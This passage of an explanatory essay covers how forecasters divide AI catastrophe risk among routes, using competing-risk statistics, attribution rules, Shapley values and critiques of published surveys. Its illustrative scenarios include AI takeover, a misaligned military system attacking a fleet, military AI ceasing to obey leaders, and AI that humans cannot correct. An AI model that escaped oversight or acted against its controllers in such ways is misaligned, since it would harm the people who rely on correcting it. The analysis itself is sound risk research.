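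### How would the other routes be removed?

Another problem is that the only-risk chance depends on how the forecaster imagines the other routes disappearing. Young and colleagues argue that this quantity is well defined only if there is a sufficiently well-defined way to eliminate the competing events, and they find it hard to imagine such a way to eliminate death.

The chance of takeover if misuse were impossible depends on what makes misuse impossible. If vaccines and air filters made engineered pathogens harmless, takeover would be about as likely as before. If governments banned powerful AI systems, the ban would prevent most takeovers too. If developers trained systems to obey only a few trusted people, the effect on takeover would be hard to predict. The 33.0% in the example assumes that takeover's rate stays at 2% whatever removes misuse and war.

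A forecaster can avoid this difficulty by directly estimating the probability that an AI catastrophe occurs by 2100 and that the first one is a takeover. That outcome either will or won't happen in the actual world.

### What the records of past deaths leave open

Medical researchers can record when each patient died and of what cause, but these records don't show how the causes depend on each other. Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that for any such record, some set of independent risks would produce exactly the same record. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit the data perfectly even if the assumption is false.

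Suppose we had records of 100 civilisations that built advanced AI. Takeover destroyed 30 of them, misuse destroyed 20, and 50 survived the period. If all 20 victims of misuse would otherwise have suffered a takeover soon afterwards, the chance of takeover if it were the only risk is 50%. If none of them would have, it is 30%. If the risks were independent and their rates constant, it is 34%. The records are identical in all three cases, because nobody can observe a takeover in a civilisation that misuse has already destroyed.

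Tsiatis gives a mathematical example with two causes of death, in which individuals who would live long under one cause tend to die early under the other. With one of the settings in the paper, the true chance of dying of the first cause by age 5, if it were the only one, is 39%. An analyst who had perfect data but assumed independence would calculate 53%. (Age is in arbitrary units.)

*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which more detailed data about individuals, such as their age or treatment, can be used to recover the dependence between risks. The results require particular kinds of statistical model and many individuals who differ in known ways. Humanity has only one history, which so far includes no AI catastrophe, so a forecaster has to guess both how likely each route is and how the routes depend on each other, and will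 have no later count of cases with which to correct either guess.

This problem affects total risk less than it affects the only-risk chances. First-event chances add up to the total whether or not the routes are independent, so a forecaster who estimates them directly can find the total without judging what would have happened after the first catastrophe. The forecaster needs that judgment only to convert first-event chances into only-risk chances. In the 20-year example, a 28.8% first-event chance of takeover is consistent with an only-risk chance anywhere from 28.8% to 50.3%.

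### When the first catastrophe leaves survivors

No further catastrophe can happen after extinction, but one can still follow a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. Sørensen and colleagues use the term "semi-competing risks" for cases where one event can rule out a second, but the second can't rule out the first. An AI takeover that kills everyone prevents any later war, whereas most wars would leave enough people and computers for a later takeover.

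*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on competition between states to build advanced AI, says the risks are "not one-shot" and could occur long after such AI exists. An earlier catastrophe can also change the later risks. McAleese thinks war could increase the risk from AI, perhaps because frightened governments would take fewer precautions. A catastrophe could instead lower the later risks by destroying the chip factories that AI development needs, or by persuading the survivors to ban it.

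The effect on takeover can be calculated for the 20-year example if misuse and war leave survivors:

| Takeover's yearly rate after a misuse or war catastrophe | Chance of a takeover catastrophe within 20 years |
|---|---|
| Falls to zero | 28.8% |
| Halves to 1% | 31.0% |
| Stays at 2% | 33.0% |
| Doubles to 4% | 36.2% |

The chance of at least one catastrophe is 50.3% in every row, because later events can't affect whether a first one occurs. But someone who wants the probability of takeover itself, for instance because only takeover would be permanent, can't use the 28.8% chance that takeover comes first, because it leaves out every takeover that follows an earlier disaster.

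Good outcomes can end the sequence too. McAleese argues that an aligned superintelligent system could eliminate all further existential risks. Suppose such a system arrives at a yearly rate of 3.5%, the same as the combined rate of the three catastrophes. The chance of a catastrophe within 20 years then falls from 50.3% to 37.7%, because in many futures the system arrives before any catastrophe. A forecaster who calculates a total from yearly rates but leaves out this possibility will overestimate the risk, even if the routes don't overlap.

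### Catastrophes without a date

To decide which catastrophe came first, a forecaster needs a date for each. A gradual loss of control may not have one, though a nuclear war does. In the slow collapses that Kasirzadeh calls accumulative, a forecaster could date the catastrophe to the first serious disruption, the point at which recovery became impossible, the final shock, or the collapse itself.

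Suppose governments start handing decisions to AI systems in 2030, and by 2040 no government could take those decisions back. A war in 2048 kills hundreds of millions of people, and by 2055 the survivors have no influence over how society is run. The loss of control comes before the war if we date it from 2040, but after the war if we date it from 2055.

The choice of date can also change the total. Without the war, this future would count as a catastrophe "by 2050" under the earlier date but not under the later one. Statisticians have methods for events whose date is unknown, such as an infection that occurred between two blood tests. These methods assume that a true date exists, so a forecaster has to define one before using them. One option is an observable marker, such as the first year in which no major government could switch off its AI systems without causing a famine.

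A forecaster can also treat gradual loss of control as a condition that changes the rates of other catastrophes. It then has no separate probability of coming first, but the yearly rate of war might rise from 0.5% to 1% once officials can no longer overrule their military systems. This works well if gradual loss of control matters mainly because it leads to war or takeover. It leaves out futures in which people lose control permanently without any sudden disaster, so those still need a rate and a marker for when the catastrophe occurs.

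Comparing dates doesn't prevent double counting when one event fits two routes. In the earlier example of the terrorists' pathogen, misuse and misalignment lead to catastrophe at the same moment. The forecaster has to assign that outbreak to one route before calculating the yearly rates, or the chances of each route coming first will add up to more than the chance of any catastrophe.

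## Assigning a catastrophe with several causes to one of them

To count the terrorists' pathogen only once, a forecaster has to decide whether it belongs under misuse or misalignment. An attribution rule determines which cause to count a catastrophe under when it has several. Law, medicine and everyday speech use several such rules, which can assign the same event to different causes.

Imagine that a government starts handing its military planning to AI systems in 2030, and by 2040 none of its officers can check the systems' decisions. The navy then installs a missile system that has learned, through a flaw in its training, to destroy anything that might damage it. In 2043 the system sinks part of a rival state's fleet, and no officer notices in time to stop it. The rival's leaders respond with a nuclear strike, the government strikes back, and 300 million people die. This future fits three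 routes: gradual loss of control, misalignment and war.

### Four rules applied to one war

| Rule | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | What began the chain of events? | Gradual loss of control |
| Last cause | What was the final step before the deaths? | War, because human leaders escalated |
| Principal cause | What contributed most? | Depends on the measure |
| But-for cause | Without what would it not have happened? | All three |

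The first-cause rule needs a starting point, but a forecaster can nearly always trace the chain of causes further back. For example, if the government automated its planning because it feared its rival would do so first, the chain began with an arms race.

People often favour the last cause because it is the easiest to see. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives the example of a light switch. We think of flipping the switch as the cause of the light because it is the final step, although the light also needs power, wiring and a working bulb.

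In law, a "proximate cause" is one connected closely enough to the harm to carry legal responsibility, and it need not be the last cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a later human act breaks the causal chain in Anglo-American law only if, among other things, the person acts voluntarily, with great culpability, and without a motive supplied by the earlier act. The rival's leaders were responding to the misaligned system's attack, so the attack supplied their motive. By analogy with the legal rule, the attack is still a proximate cause of the nuclear war. But if the leaders had wanted to destroy their neighbour for years and used the attack as a pretext, the chain would break and the catastrophe would count only as war.

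Some forecasting questions are about a catastrophe's principal cause, which depends on how we measure contributions. Say the attack on the fleet killed 5,000 people and raised the chance of nuclear war that year from 0.1% to 30%. Nearly all the deaths came from the leaders' decisions, so war is the principal cause if we count deaths. But the attack made nuclear war 300 times as likely, while the decision to strike only raised the chance from 30% to 100%, so misalignment is the principal cause if we compare how many times each multiplied the chance of war. The American Law Institute once recommended a similar test of whether an act was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it circular and vague.

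All three routes meet the but-for rule, so the rule cannot be used to pick one. Officers who could check the system would have stopped the missiles, a system with the intended goal would not have fired them, and more cautious leaders would have contained the clash. A forecaster who counts the war under every but-for cause therefore counts it three times.

The but-for rule also counts too many things as causes. The encyclopedia notes that England's defeat of the Spanish Armada probably depended on timber in Scotland and on Henry VIII's obesity. By the same test, the invention of the transistor would be a cause of every possible AI catastrophe. The rule is useful only after a forecaster has decided which causes count as routes.

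### Jointly necessary causes and overdetermination

Removing any one of its causes would have prevented the missile war and saved all 300 million people, so the whole catastrophe can be assigned to each route.

In a case of overdetermination, each of several causes would have been enough on its own to produce the outcome. The standard legal example is two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. The house would still have burned if there had been only one fire, so neither fire is a but-for cause. Courts hold each person who culpably set a fire liable, rather than concluding that nobody caused the damage.

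An AI catastrophe could have two causes, each sufficient on its own. If a misaligned system and a terrorist group release different pathogens in the same week, and either would have killed a tenth of humanity, then stopping only one of them would not prevent a catastrophe. A forecaster who counts only but-for causes, meaning those without which the catastrophe would not have happened, would count this future under neither route, which makes the total too low.

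Some legal theorists instead use the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough for the harm. The terrorists' pathogen and the lack of a vaccine were together enough for a catastrophe, and the lack of a vaccine would not have been enough alone. The same is true of the system's pathogen. Both routes therefore count as causes, so adding their probabilities counts that future twice.

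If one fire destroys the house before the other arrives, only the earlier fire caused the damage. This is called pre-emption. Counting only the catastrophe that comes first applies the same idea to AI routes. However, preventing the earlier fire would not have saved the house, because the later one would have destroyed it.

Overlapping routes can have either structure. If one route causes another, or one event is both misuse and misalignment, both routes are usually necessary for the catastrophe. The terrorists in the earlier example would have attacked only one city if the system had been obedient, and the system might never have had a chance to design a pathogen without their request. Two separate catastrophes in one future, such as a pandemic in 2035 and a takeover in 2070, overdetermine the answer to whether at least one catastrophe occurs, because preventing the pandemic does not change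 that answer if the takeover still happens.

### Why shares of a disease can add up to more than 100%

The epidemiologists Rothman and Greenland define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces a disease, and call each condition in the set a component cause. In one of their examples, a head injury permanently damages someone's balance, and many years later that person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury, the ice, the person's shoes and the lack of a handrail are all component causes.

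An attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred without a given cause. To show why these fractions can exceed 100%, Rothman and Greenland use invented rates of head and neck cancer:

| Cases per 100,000 people per year | No alcohol | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-smokers** | 1 | 3 |
| **Smokers** | 4 | 12 |

If the people who both smoke and drink had never smoked, their rate would be 3 instead of 12, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. If they had never drunk alcohol, their rate would be 4, so 67% are attributable to alcohol. The two fractions add up to 142%.

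The excess comes from cases that need both habits. Of the 12 cases, one would occur without either habit, smoking by itself adds three, and alcohol by itself adds two. If no case is overdetermined, the other six need both habits. Both fractions include these six, so adding the fractions counts them twice. Eliminating both habits would prevent 11 of the 12 cases, or 92%. The inclusion-exclusion formula gives the same answer: 75% + 67% − 50% = 92%.

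The totals for real diseases can be even higher. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* reports that the fractions for lung cancer add up to 133%, and those for ischaemic heart disease to almost 270%. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes a debate over whether such totals are acceptable. It cites Rowe, Powell and Flanders, who defended them in 2004 by arguing that several risk factors can contribute to the same disease.

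Rothman and Greenland also describe a dispute from the 1970s, when scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left. The objection wrongly assumes that every cancer has a single cause. Someone who argues that misuse can account for at most 10% of AI risk because takeover accounts for 90% makes the same mistake, unless the figures come from a partition.

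An attributable fraction also depends on which conditions vary. Fowl develop a trait called yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will conclude that the trait is genetic, while one who gives different feed to birds of the susceptible strain will attribute it to diet. Similarly, if every army had stopped checking its AI systems and only some systems were misaligned, wars like the one in 2043 would seem to result from misalignment. If every system were misaligned and only some armies had stopped checking, the same wars would seem to result from a loss of control.

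Defining a cause broadly can make it look more important than it is. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, notes that if being over 15 counted as a risk factor for breast cancer, its attributable fraction could be 100%. An analyst could likewise attribute almost every AI catastrophe to a route called "poor governance". Levine adds that a preventable share means little without a specified intervention, since reducing obesity through diet and exercise would affect death rates very differently from reducing it through liposuction.

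Overdetermination and pre-emption have the opposite effect, since they make the preventable share smaller than the share a cause produced. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) distinguishes all the cases that an exposure caused from those that would not have occurred by the end of the study without it. In a forecast, the difference depends on the period it covers. Suppose a takeover in 2045 forestalls a war that would have broken out in 2070. Preventing the takeover would prevent a catastrophe by 2050 but not by 2100, because the war would then break out.

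Knowing the total risk under every combination of causes may not be enough to tell how the causes work together. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives an example with two people and two exposures. One person falls ill after either exposure, and the other only after both. Each exposure alone therefore makes one person ill, and both exposures together make both people ill. The numbers would be the same if one person were susceptible only to the first exposure and the other only to the second, so that no illness had shared causes. A forecaster who knew the total risk with and without each route to AI catastrophe might still not know how often the routes overlap.

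### One underlying cause for each death

Official death statistics avoid double counting by giving each death one cause. An international conference agreed in 1948 to use the "underlying cause", according to the World Health Organization's page *Cause of death*. The underlying cause is the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death". If someone dies of an injury, it is whatever led to the injury, such as a car crash or an assault.

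A doctor filling in a death certificate starts with the condition that directly led to death and works backwards. The example in *Medical certification, ICD mortality coding, and reporting mortality associated with COVID-19*, a WHO technical note, lists acute respiratory distress syndrome, due to pneumonia, due to COVID-19, so the underlying cause is COVID-19. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* has eight steps for finding the starting point of such a sequence, and WHO provides software that applies the rules.

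If a hypothetical war in 2043 were recorded the way a death certificate records a death, the entries might be nuclear strikes, caused by a misaligned system's attack, which was caused by a loss of human control over military planning. The underlying cause would then be gradual loss of control. But in one of the WHO's steps for choosing the underlying cause, the coder looks for a condition that caused all the entries above it. The loss of control did not give the system its goal and only left officers unable to stop the attack. A coder could instead start the chain with the system's flawed training and count the war under misalignment.

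The medical rule works because doctors and coders broadly agree on how far back to go in the chain of causes. A death certificate lists COVID-19 but not the crowded bus where the patient caught it. Forecasters have no such convention for AI catastrophes, and they would need one to compare figures that assign each catastrophe to its first cause.

### Three ways to divide the same total

In the earlier example, takeover leads to catastrophe in 12% of futures, misuse in 8% and war in 6%, and the total risk is 20.5%. The forecaster can divide this risk among the routes in at least three ways.

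| Method | Takeover | Misuse | War | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every catastrophe fully under each of its routes | 12% | 8% | 6% | **26%** |
| Count only what removing the route would prevent, if all overlaps are overdetermined | 8.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | **15.5%** |
| Split each overlap equally | 10.2% | 5.7% | 4.7% | **20.5%** |

(The rounded figures in the last row add up to 20.6%.)

The top row gives the probability that each route leads to catastrophe. If every catastrophe in the overlaps required all of its causes, removing a route would lower the total by the same amount. For takeover, that is the full 12 points.

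The middle row also shows the effect of removing one route, but assumes that the other routes in each overlap would still cause a catastrophe. If this is true of only some overlaps, removing takeover lowers the total by between 8.5 and 12 points.

Adding two entries in either row does not give the effect of removing both routes. If the overlaps are overdetermined, removing both takeover and misuse leaves the 6% risk from war, so the total falls by 14.5 percentage points. This is more than 8.5 + 3.5 = 12, because some catastrophes are prevented only by removing both routes. If the causes are jointly necessary, only the 3.5% of futures with war alone remain, so the total falls by 17 points. This is less than 12 + 8 = 20, because removing either route alone would prevent the catastrophes they share.

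The bottom row answers the question "How can we divide the total risk so that the shares add up?" Takeover gets the 8.5% of futures in which it is the only route, half of each overlap with one other route, and a third of the overlap with both:

8.5% + 1.25% + 0.25% + 0.17% = 10.2%

This equal split is the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* defines each contributor's share as the amount it adds, averaged over all possible orders in which the contributors can be added. The paper notes that this is provably the only solution that satisfies a set of conditions, including that the shares add up to the whole.

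Epidemiologists use the same idea to divide disease among risk factors. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, imagine removing the factors from a population one after another and calculate how much disease each removal prevents. The sum does not depend on the order of removal, but the result for each factor does, so they average over different orders. Their stroke data include ten risk factors, which can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so they use a random sample of orders.

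Three routes can be removed in only six orders. If the overlaps are overdetermined, removing takeover lowers the total by 8.5 points when it goes first and by 12 points when it goes last, and the average over all six orders is 10.2. If the causes are jointly necessary, the first and last figures are reversed, but the average is still 10.2. The forecaster can therefore calculate the equal split without knowing whether the overlaps are overdetermined or jointly necessary, as long as they are all of the same kind.

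Shares can be unequal when the routes combine in more complicated ways. Suppose that in the futures with all three routes, catastrophe requires takeover and at least one of misuse and war. Takeover's Shapley share of those futures is then two thirds, and misuse and war get a sixth each.

The routes can also affect one another. Ferguson and colleagues account for a better diet lowering blood pressure, so removing high blood pressure brings less benefit if diet has already improved. Similarly, restoring human control over military planning might make war less likely, in which case a forecaster who removes gradual loss of control first would find less risk left to attribute to war.

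The Shapley value also has drawbacks. The 10.2% it assigns to takeover is neither the probability of a takeover catastrophe nor, in general, the reduction in risk from preventing takeovers. The shares also depend on how finely the list divides the routes. If a catastrophe needs both a misaligned system and a terrorist, misalignment and misuse each get half. If the list splits misuse into "theft of the system" and "terrorist attack", and the same catastrophe needs all three, misalignment gets a third.

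Some epidemiologists doubt that such a division makes sense. For yellow shanks, Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to allocate part of the causation to genes and part to diet. Levine cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who argued in 1978 that dividing causality among interacting factors is meaningless. A forecaster who accepts this can still report combined causes separately. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes "causal pie weights", which give a share to each class of sufficient cause and add up to 100%. In the cancer example, half of the cases would need both smoking and alcohol, 25% only smoking, 17% only alcohol, and 8% neither. The seven cells divide up AI routes in a similar way, but they don't show whether the causes in a combination were all necessary or each sufficient alone.

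### Should forecasters sort catastrophes by a single cause?

Researchers often divide AI risks into accidents and misuse, but some object to this division even when no one is adding up probabilities. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that the two labels usually describe only the last step in a longer causal chain. They propose adding a structural perspective, which means also examining how technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives affect the technology.

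Their historical example is the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, European railways contributed to its outbreak because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended and nobody had to misuse them, so neither label fits. (Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.)

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss an Uber self-driving car that killed a person in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

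On the structural view, changing one person's behaviour often leaves the risk almost unchanged. If one Uber engineer had refused to turn off the brake, the same pressure might have led a colleague to do it. In that case the pressure is a but-for cause, and no single engineer's decision is. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

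Adding "structural" as a third category beside accident and misuse would create more overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that some risks with structural causes also fit the other two categories, and that a category for risks where structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with a structural cause, so a forecaster adding up the three probabilities could count such an event twice.

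In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objects more strongly to the two labels. To Krueger, "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the disaster, and "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted it. Krueger expects something in between, where people knowingly accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. Calling the result an accident would excuse developers who should have known better.

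Several researchers defended the word "accident" in the comments. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper on misuse and misalignment, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes wanted some way to distinguish an AI system that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that does so because they wanted it to. Byrnes said newcomers tend to assume that warnings about AI are about the deliberate kind.

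Part of this disagreement is about why we name causes. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes explaining an event from assigning responsibility for it. Krueger worries mainly that "accident" assigns too little responsibility, whereas Byrnes uses the word to explain what went wrong. Byrnes did agree that the two labels are a poor way to divide existential risk from AI, because they leave out wars that kill all of humanity even though both sides' systems do what their owners want.

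Rob Bensinger suggested a rule for cases that fit both labels. If someone tries to become a dictator using an AI system but fails to align it, the disaster counts as an accident, because that person's intentions don't matter if the system won't carry them out. The rule works well for the failed dictator, but it is unclear how it applies to the terrorists' pathogen, because the terrorists got the attack they wanted and also a global pandemic they had not planned.

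The practical reason to keep the labels is that they point to different remedies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe associate misuse with changing a malicious person's motives or access, and accidents with making engineers more careful and competent. Structural causes call for shared norms and institutions, because no company or country can remove them alone. The labels can still help identify remedies when a catastrophe has more than one label. In the war of 2043, either better training of the missile system or a treaty that kept officers in control could have prevented the catastrophe. If two pathogens are on their way, one because of misuse and the other because of misalignment, and either would be enough to cause a catastrophe, humanity needs a remedy for both causes.

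## Estimates that divide AI catastrophe among routes

Some forecasters publish a separate probability for each route to AI catastrophe. Whether a reader can add these figures depends on what event each one describes and whether the routes are mutually exclusive.

### The 2020 survey of AI safety researchers

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports a survey that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran in August 2020. They contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then estimate the probability of five scenarios and of "other scenarios". Two of the five, the influence-seeking and easy-to-measure scenarios, come from a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

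- **Superintelligence:** a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- **Influence-seeking:** training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence. Once they are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future.
- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
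- **War:** AI worsens a war between humans, whose deliberate actions cause a catastrophe that would not have happened without AI.
- **Misuse:** one or more people or groups cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the five scenarios and 25% for "other". Respondents disagreed widely. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, yet 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. They had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

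These figures are shares of the total risk. An answer of 12% for misuse means that if an AI catastrophe happens, the respondent thinks there is a 12% chance it comes from misuse. A respondent's probability of a misuse catastrophe is therefore their share for misuse multiplied by their own estimate of the total risk. Scott Alexander reports in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that the median estimate of the total was about 10%, with answers from 0.1% to 100%.

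Multiplying a group's typical total risk by the typical share it assigns to one route can give the wrong probability for that route. Suppose one respondent puts the total risk at 2% and misuse's share at 20%, while another puts them at 50% and 80%. Their probabilities for a misuse catastrophe are 0.4% and 40%, which average 20.2%. Multiplying the average total (26%) by the average share (50%) gives 13%.

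### Which scenarios exclude each other?

Two of the five scenario definitions contain exclusions. The definition of easy-to-measure goals excludes cases where the superintelligence or influence-seeking scenarios "also occur". The definition of misuse excludes any catastrophe "caused by misuse in a war that would not have occurred" without AI. These exclusions cover only three of the ten possible pairs of scenarios.

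| Pair | Excluded? | A future that fits both |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, easy-to-measure goals | Yes | None |
| Influence-seeking, easy-to-measure goals | Yes | None |
| War, misuse | Partly | In a war that would have happened anyway, one side uses AI to design a pathogen that wipes out humanity |
| Superintelligence, influence-seeking | No | Many AI systems seize power together, then one of them defeats the rest |
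| Superintelligence, war | No | A hostile system tricks two nuclear powers into a war, then rules the survivors |
| Superintelligence, misuse | No | Terrorists order a pathogen from a hostile system, which takes over during the pandemic |
| Influence-seeking, war | No | Leaders start a nuclear war, and their military AI systems stop obeying them |
| Influence-seeking, misuse | No | Criminals use AI to shut down power grids, and many other systems exploit the chaos |
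| Easy-to-measure goals, war | No | AI advisers that aim to raise leaders' poll ratings keep recommending confrontation, until the leaders launch their missiles |
| Easy-to-measure goals, misuse | No | A dictator uses AI to crush all dissent, and the systems that run the state maximise measured loyalty |

War and misuse can overlap because the war scenario includes wars that AI only made worse, while the misuse definition leaves out only wars that would not have happened without AI. Superintelligence and influence-seeking nearly exclude each other, since one describes a single system and the other describes many, but the same future can contain both. The definitions don't exclude misuse of a system that is also hostile, so the terrorists' pathogen from the earlier example could count under both superintelligence and misuse.

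In the comments on the survey results, a reader used the figures to compare the importance of different fields of work, and concluded that improving cooperation would be only about half as important as solving the hardest version of alignment. One of the survey's authors replied that the scenarios overlap and do not match fields of work one to one. The reader thought the overlaps were fairly small, especially between war or misuse and the three scenarios about AI systems' own goals.

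The survey's definitions allow overlap in all six pairs of that kind. The overlap could still be small if hostile AI systems rarely play a part in wars or terrorist attacks, but the survey had no question about that. The authors found only weak correlations between answers about some scenarios. These correlations show whether respondents who thought war likely also thought misuse likely, but not how often respondents expected both in the same future.

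### Did the answers have to total 100%?

The means for the five scenarios add up to between 75% and 90%, and adding 25% for "other" brings the total to between 100% and 115%. If the lowest of the five means was 15% and the highest 18%, as the published range suggests, the total is between 103% and 112%.

A total above 100% is not necessarily a mistake, as with the attributable fractions for a disease. If the list covers every AI catastrophe, a total of 107% would mean that the average catastrophe fits 1.07 of the options. But we can't measure the overlap from the survey's figures without knowing how respondents interpreted the question. Some may have divided 100% among the options, while others judged each option separately.

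Neither the published results nor Clarke's later post, *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (2021), mentions a rule that answers had to total 100%. The post describes advice that the team followed when designing the survey, such as letting people choose a probability from a list and usually putting one question on each page, which would have made it awkward to enforce a total. But to discuss how much respondents disagreed, Clarke and colleagues compare the answers with six imaginary camps that each give 100% to one option and 0% to the rest, which treats the options as alternatives.

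Even a strict rule would not guarantee that the means total exactly 100%. Survey respondents were told to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the means came from different groups of people.

The medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%. Medians need not add up to 100%, even if the scenarios exclude each other and every respondent's answers total 100%, so the shortfall doesn't show that part of the risk is missing. Suppose three people each give 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every scenario is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%. Clarke and colleagues avoid this problem for the three scenarios about powerful misaligned systems by adding up each person's answers before taking the median. The median total is 50%, while the separate medians for those scenarios add up to at most 37.5%.

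The means for the five scenarios are also close to 16.7%, as the bias towards equal shares would produce with six options. But most individual answers were far from equal, so the means are similar largely because strong opinions cancelled out.

The authors knew that the mutual exclusivity of the survey's scenarios was a weakness. Before the launch, about ten testers completed drafts while talking through their reasoning. One tester would suggest changing whether the scenarios excluded each other, and the next would suggest changing it back. Several respondents later pointed out that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive, and Clarke agreed. Clarke also suspected that people who were happy with the list had understood the scenarios differently, and concluded that the survey should have included more open questions. In 2022 Clarke proposed a new classification in *Classifying sources of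 AI x-risk*, but was not fully satisfied with it either.

### Catastrophes from too little AI

Another objection concerned the survey's definition of a catastrophe "due to AI", which covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI system would have prevented if somebody had built one. The authors replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clearer. At least one respondent had been unsure whether to count them.

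Another reader called this a bad way to combine risks, because too much AI and too little AI need opposite remedies. The authors defended the combination, arguing that humanity could have avoided both kinds of catastrophe by making different decisions about AI.

The broad definition also affects how the total divides among the scenarios. A war that happens because nobody built a helpful AI system would have to go under "other", because the war scenario requires that developments in AI contributed to the catastrophe. Some of the 20% median for "other" may therefore come from wars and pandemics in which AI played no part. A respondent who left these cases out would have given a lower figure for "other" and higher figures for the named scenarios, even with the same expectations about the future.

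### Christiano's nested figures

In 2023 Paul Christiano published probabilities for several bad outcomes that partly contain each other. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces them as a nested list with three main entries:

- **AI takeover, 22%:** 15% for systems that humans build, and 7% for smarter systems that those systems later build.
- **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, 20%:** 11% because of a takeover, and 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war.
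- **Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI, 46%:** 22% from takeover, 9% from extinction without a takeover, and 15% from other causes, such as a permanent dystopia.

"Powerful AI" here means AI that makes human labour obsolete. The three main entries overlap, because the 46% for ruined futures already includes takeover and nearly all the mass deaths. Adding them up to get 88% would count some outcomes more than once.

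The same figures can be rearranged into cases that exclude each other:

| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover, and most humans die within ten years because of it | 11% |
| Takeover without such deaths in that period | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons | 9% |
| Future ruined in some other way | 15% |
| **Total** | **46%** |

The chance of takeover or mass death is the sum of the first three rows, which is 31%. Adding the published 22% and 20% instead gives 42%, which is too high because it counts the 11% in the top row twice.

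The table's total counts Christiano's figure for non-takeover deaths as extinction, but the figure is for most humans dying. Christiano acknowledged this simplification and thought the two probabilities were similar. If humanity recovered from some of those disasters, they would not belong in the 46%.

It is also unclear how much of the 46% to attribute to AI. Christiano thinks AI could speed up technological change so much that something else soon kills us, but he would not describe those deaths as "from AI". A forecaster who counts only takeover would report 22%, while one who counts every catastrophe that AI helped bring about might report nearly 46%.

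The remaining 54% includes bad futures as well as good ones. A commenter on the nested list gives the example of an immortal dictator whom AI keeps in power for a thousand years. This would be terrible, but it wouldn't be irreversible ruin, because humanity might eventually recover.

Another person responded to Christiano with a rough estimate of 24% for takeover, 31% for doom, 36% for a fine outcome, and 33% for a future that does not fit these categories. These figures also overlap, adding up to 124%, because the 31% for doom includes the 24% for takeover. Without takeover, the remaining three categories cover every outcome with no overlap and total 100%.

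The calculation behind these figures appears to handle overlap by counting misuse first and applying the takeover rate only to what is left. Of the 67% of futures that fit the categories, it assigns 10% to misuse, which is 6.7% of all futures. It then assigns 40% of the remainder to takeover, which is 24.1% of all futures, so the total chance of doom is 30.8%. Adding the 10% and the 40% before applying them to the 67% would have given 33.5%. This difference is small compared with the 33% of futures that fit no category. If all of those went badly, the chance of doom would be 64%.

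### Recent estimates

Few of the 2025 and 2026 estimates discussed here include an explanation of how overlap was handled. The main exceptions come from probability trees, in which each future follows a single path.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has two paths to an AI-caused existential catastrophe. Both require that transformative AI arrives (probability p₁) and that it takes over decision-making (p₂). On one path, the system is misaligned (p₃). On the other, it is aligned but not corrigible (p₄), meaning that people cannot correct it if something goes wrong. The total is:

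p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

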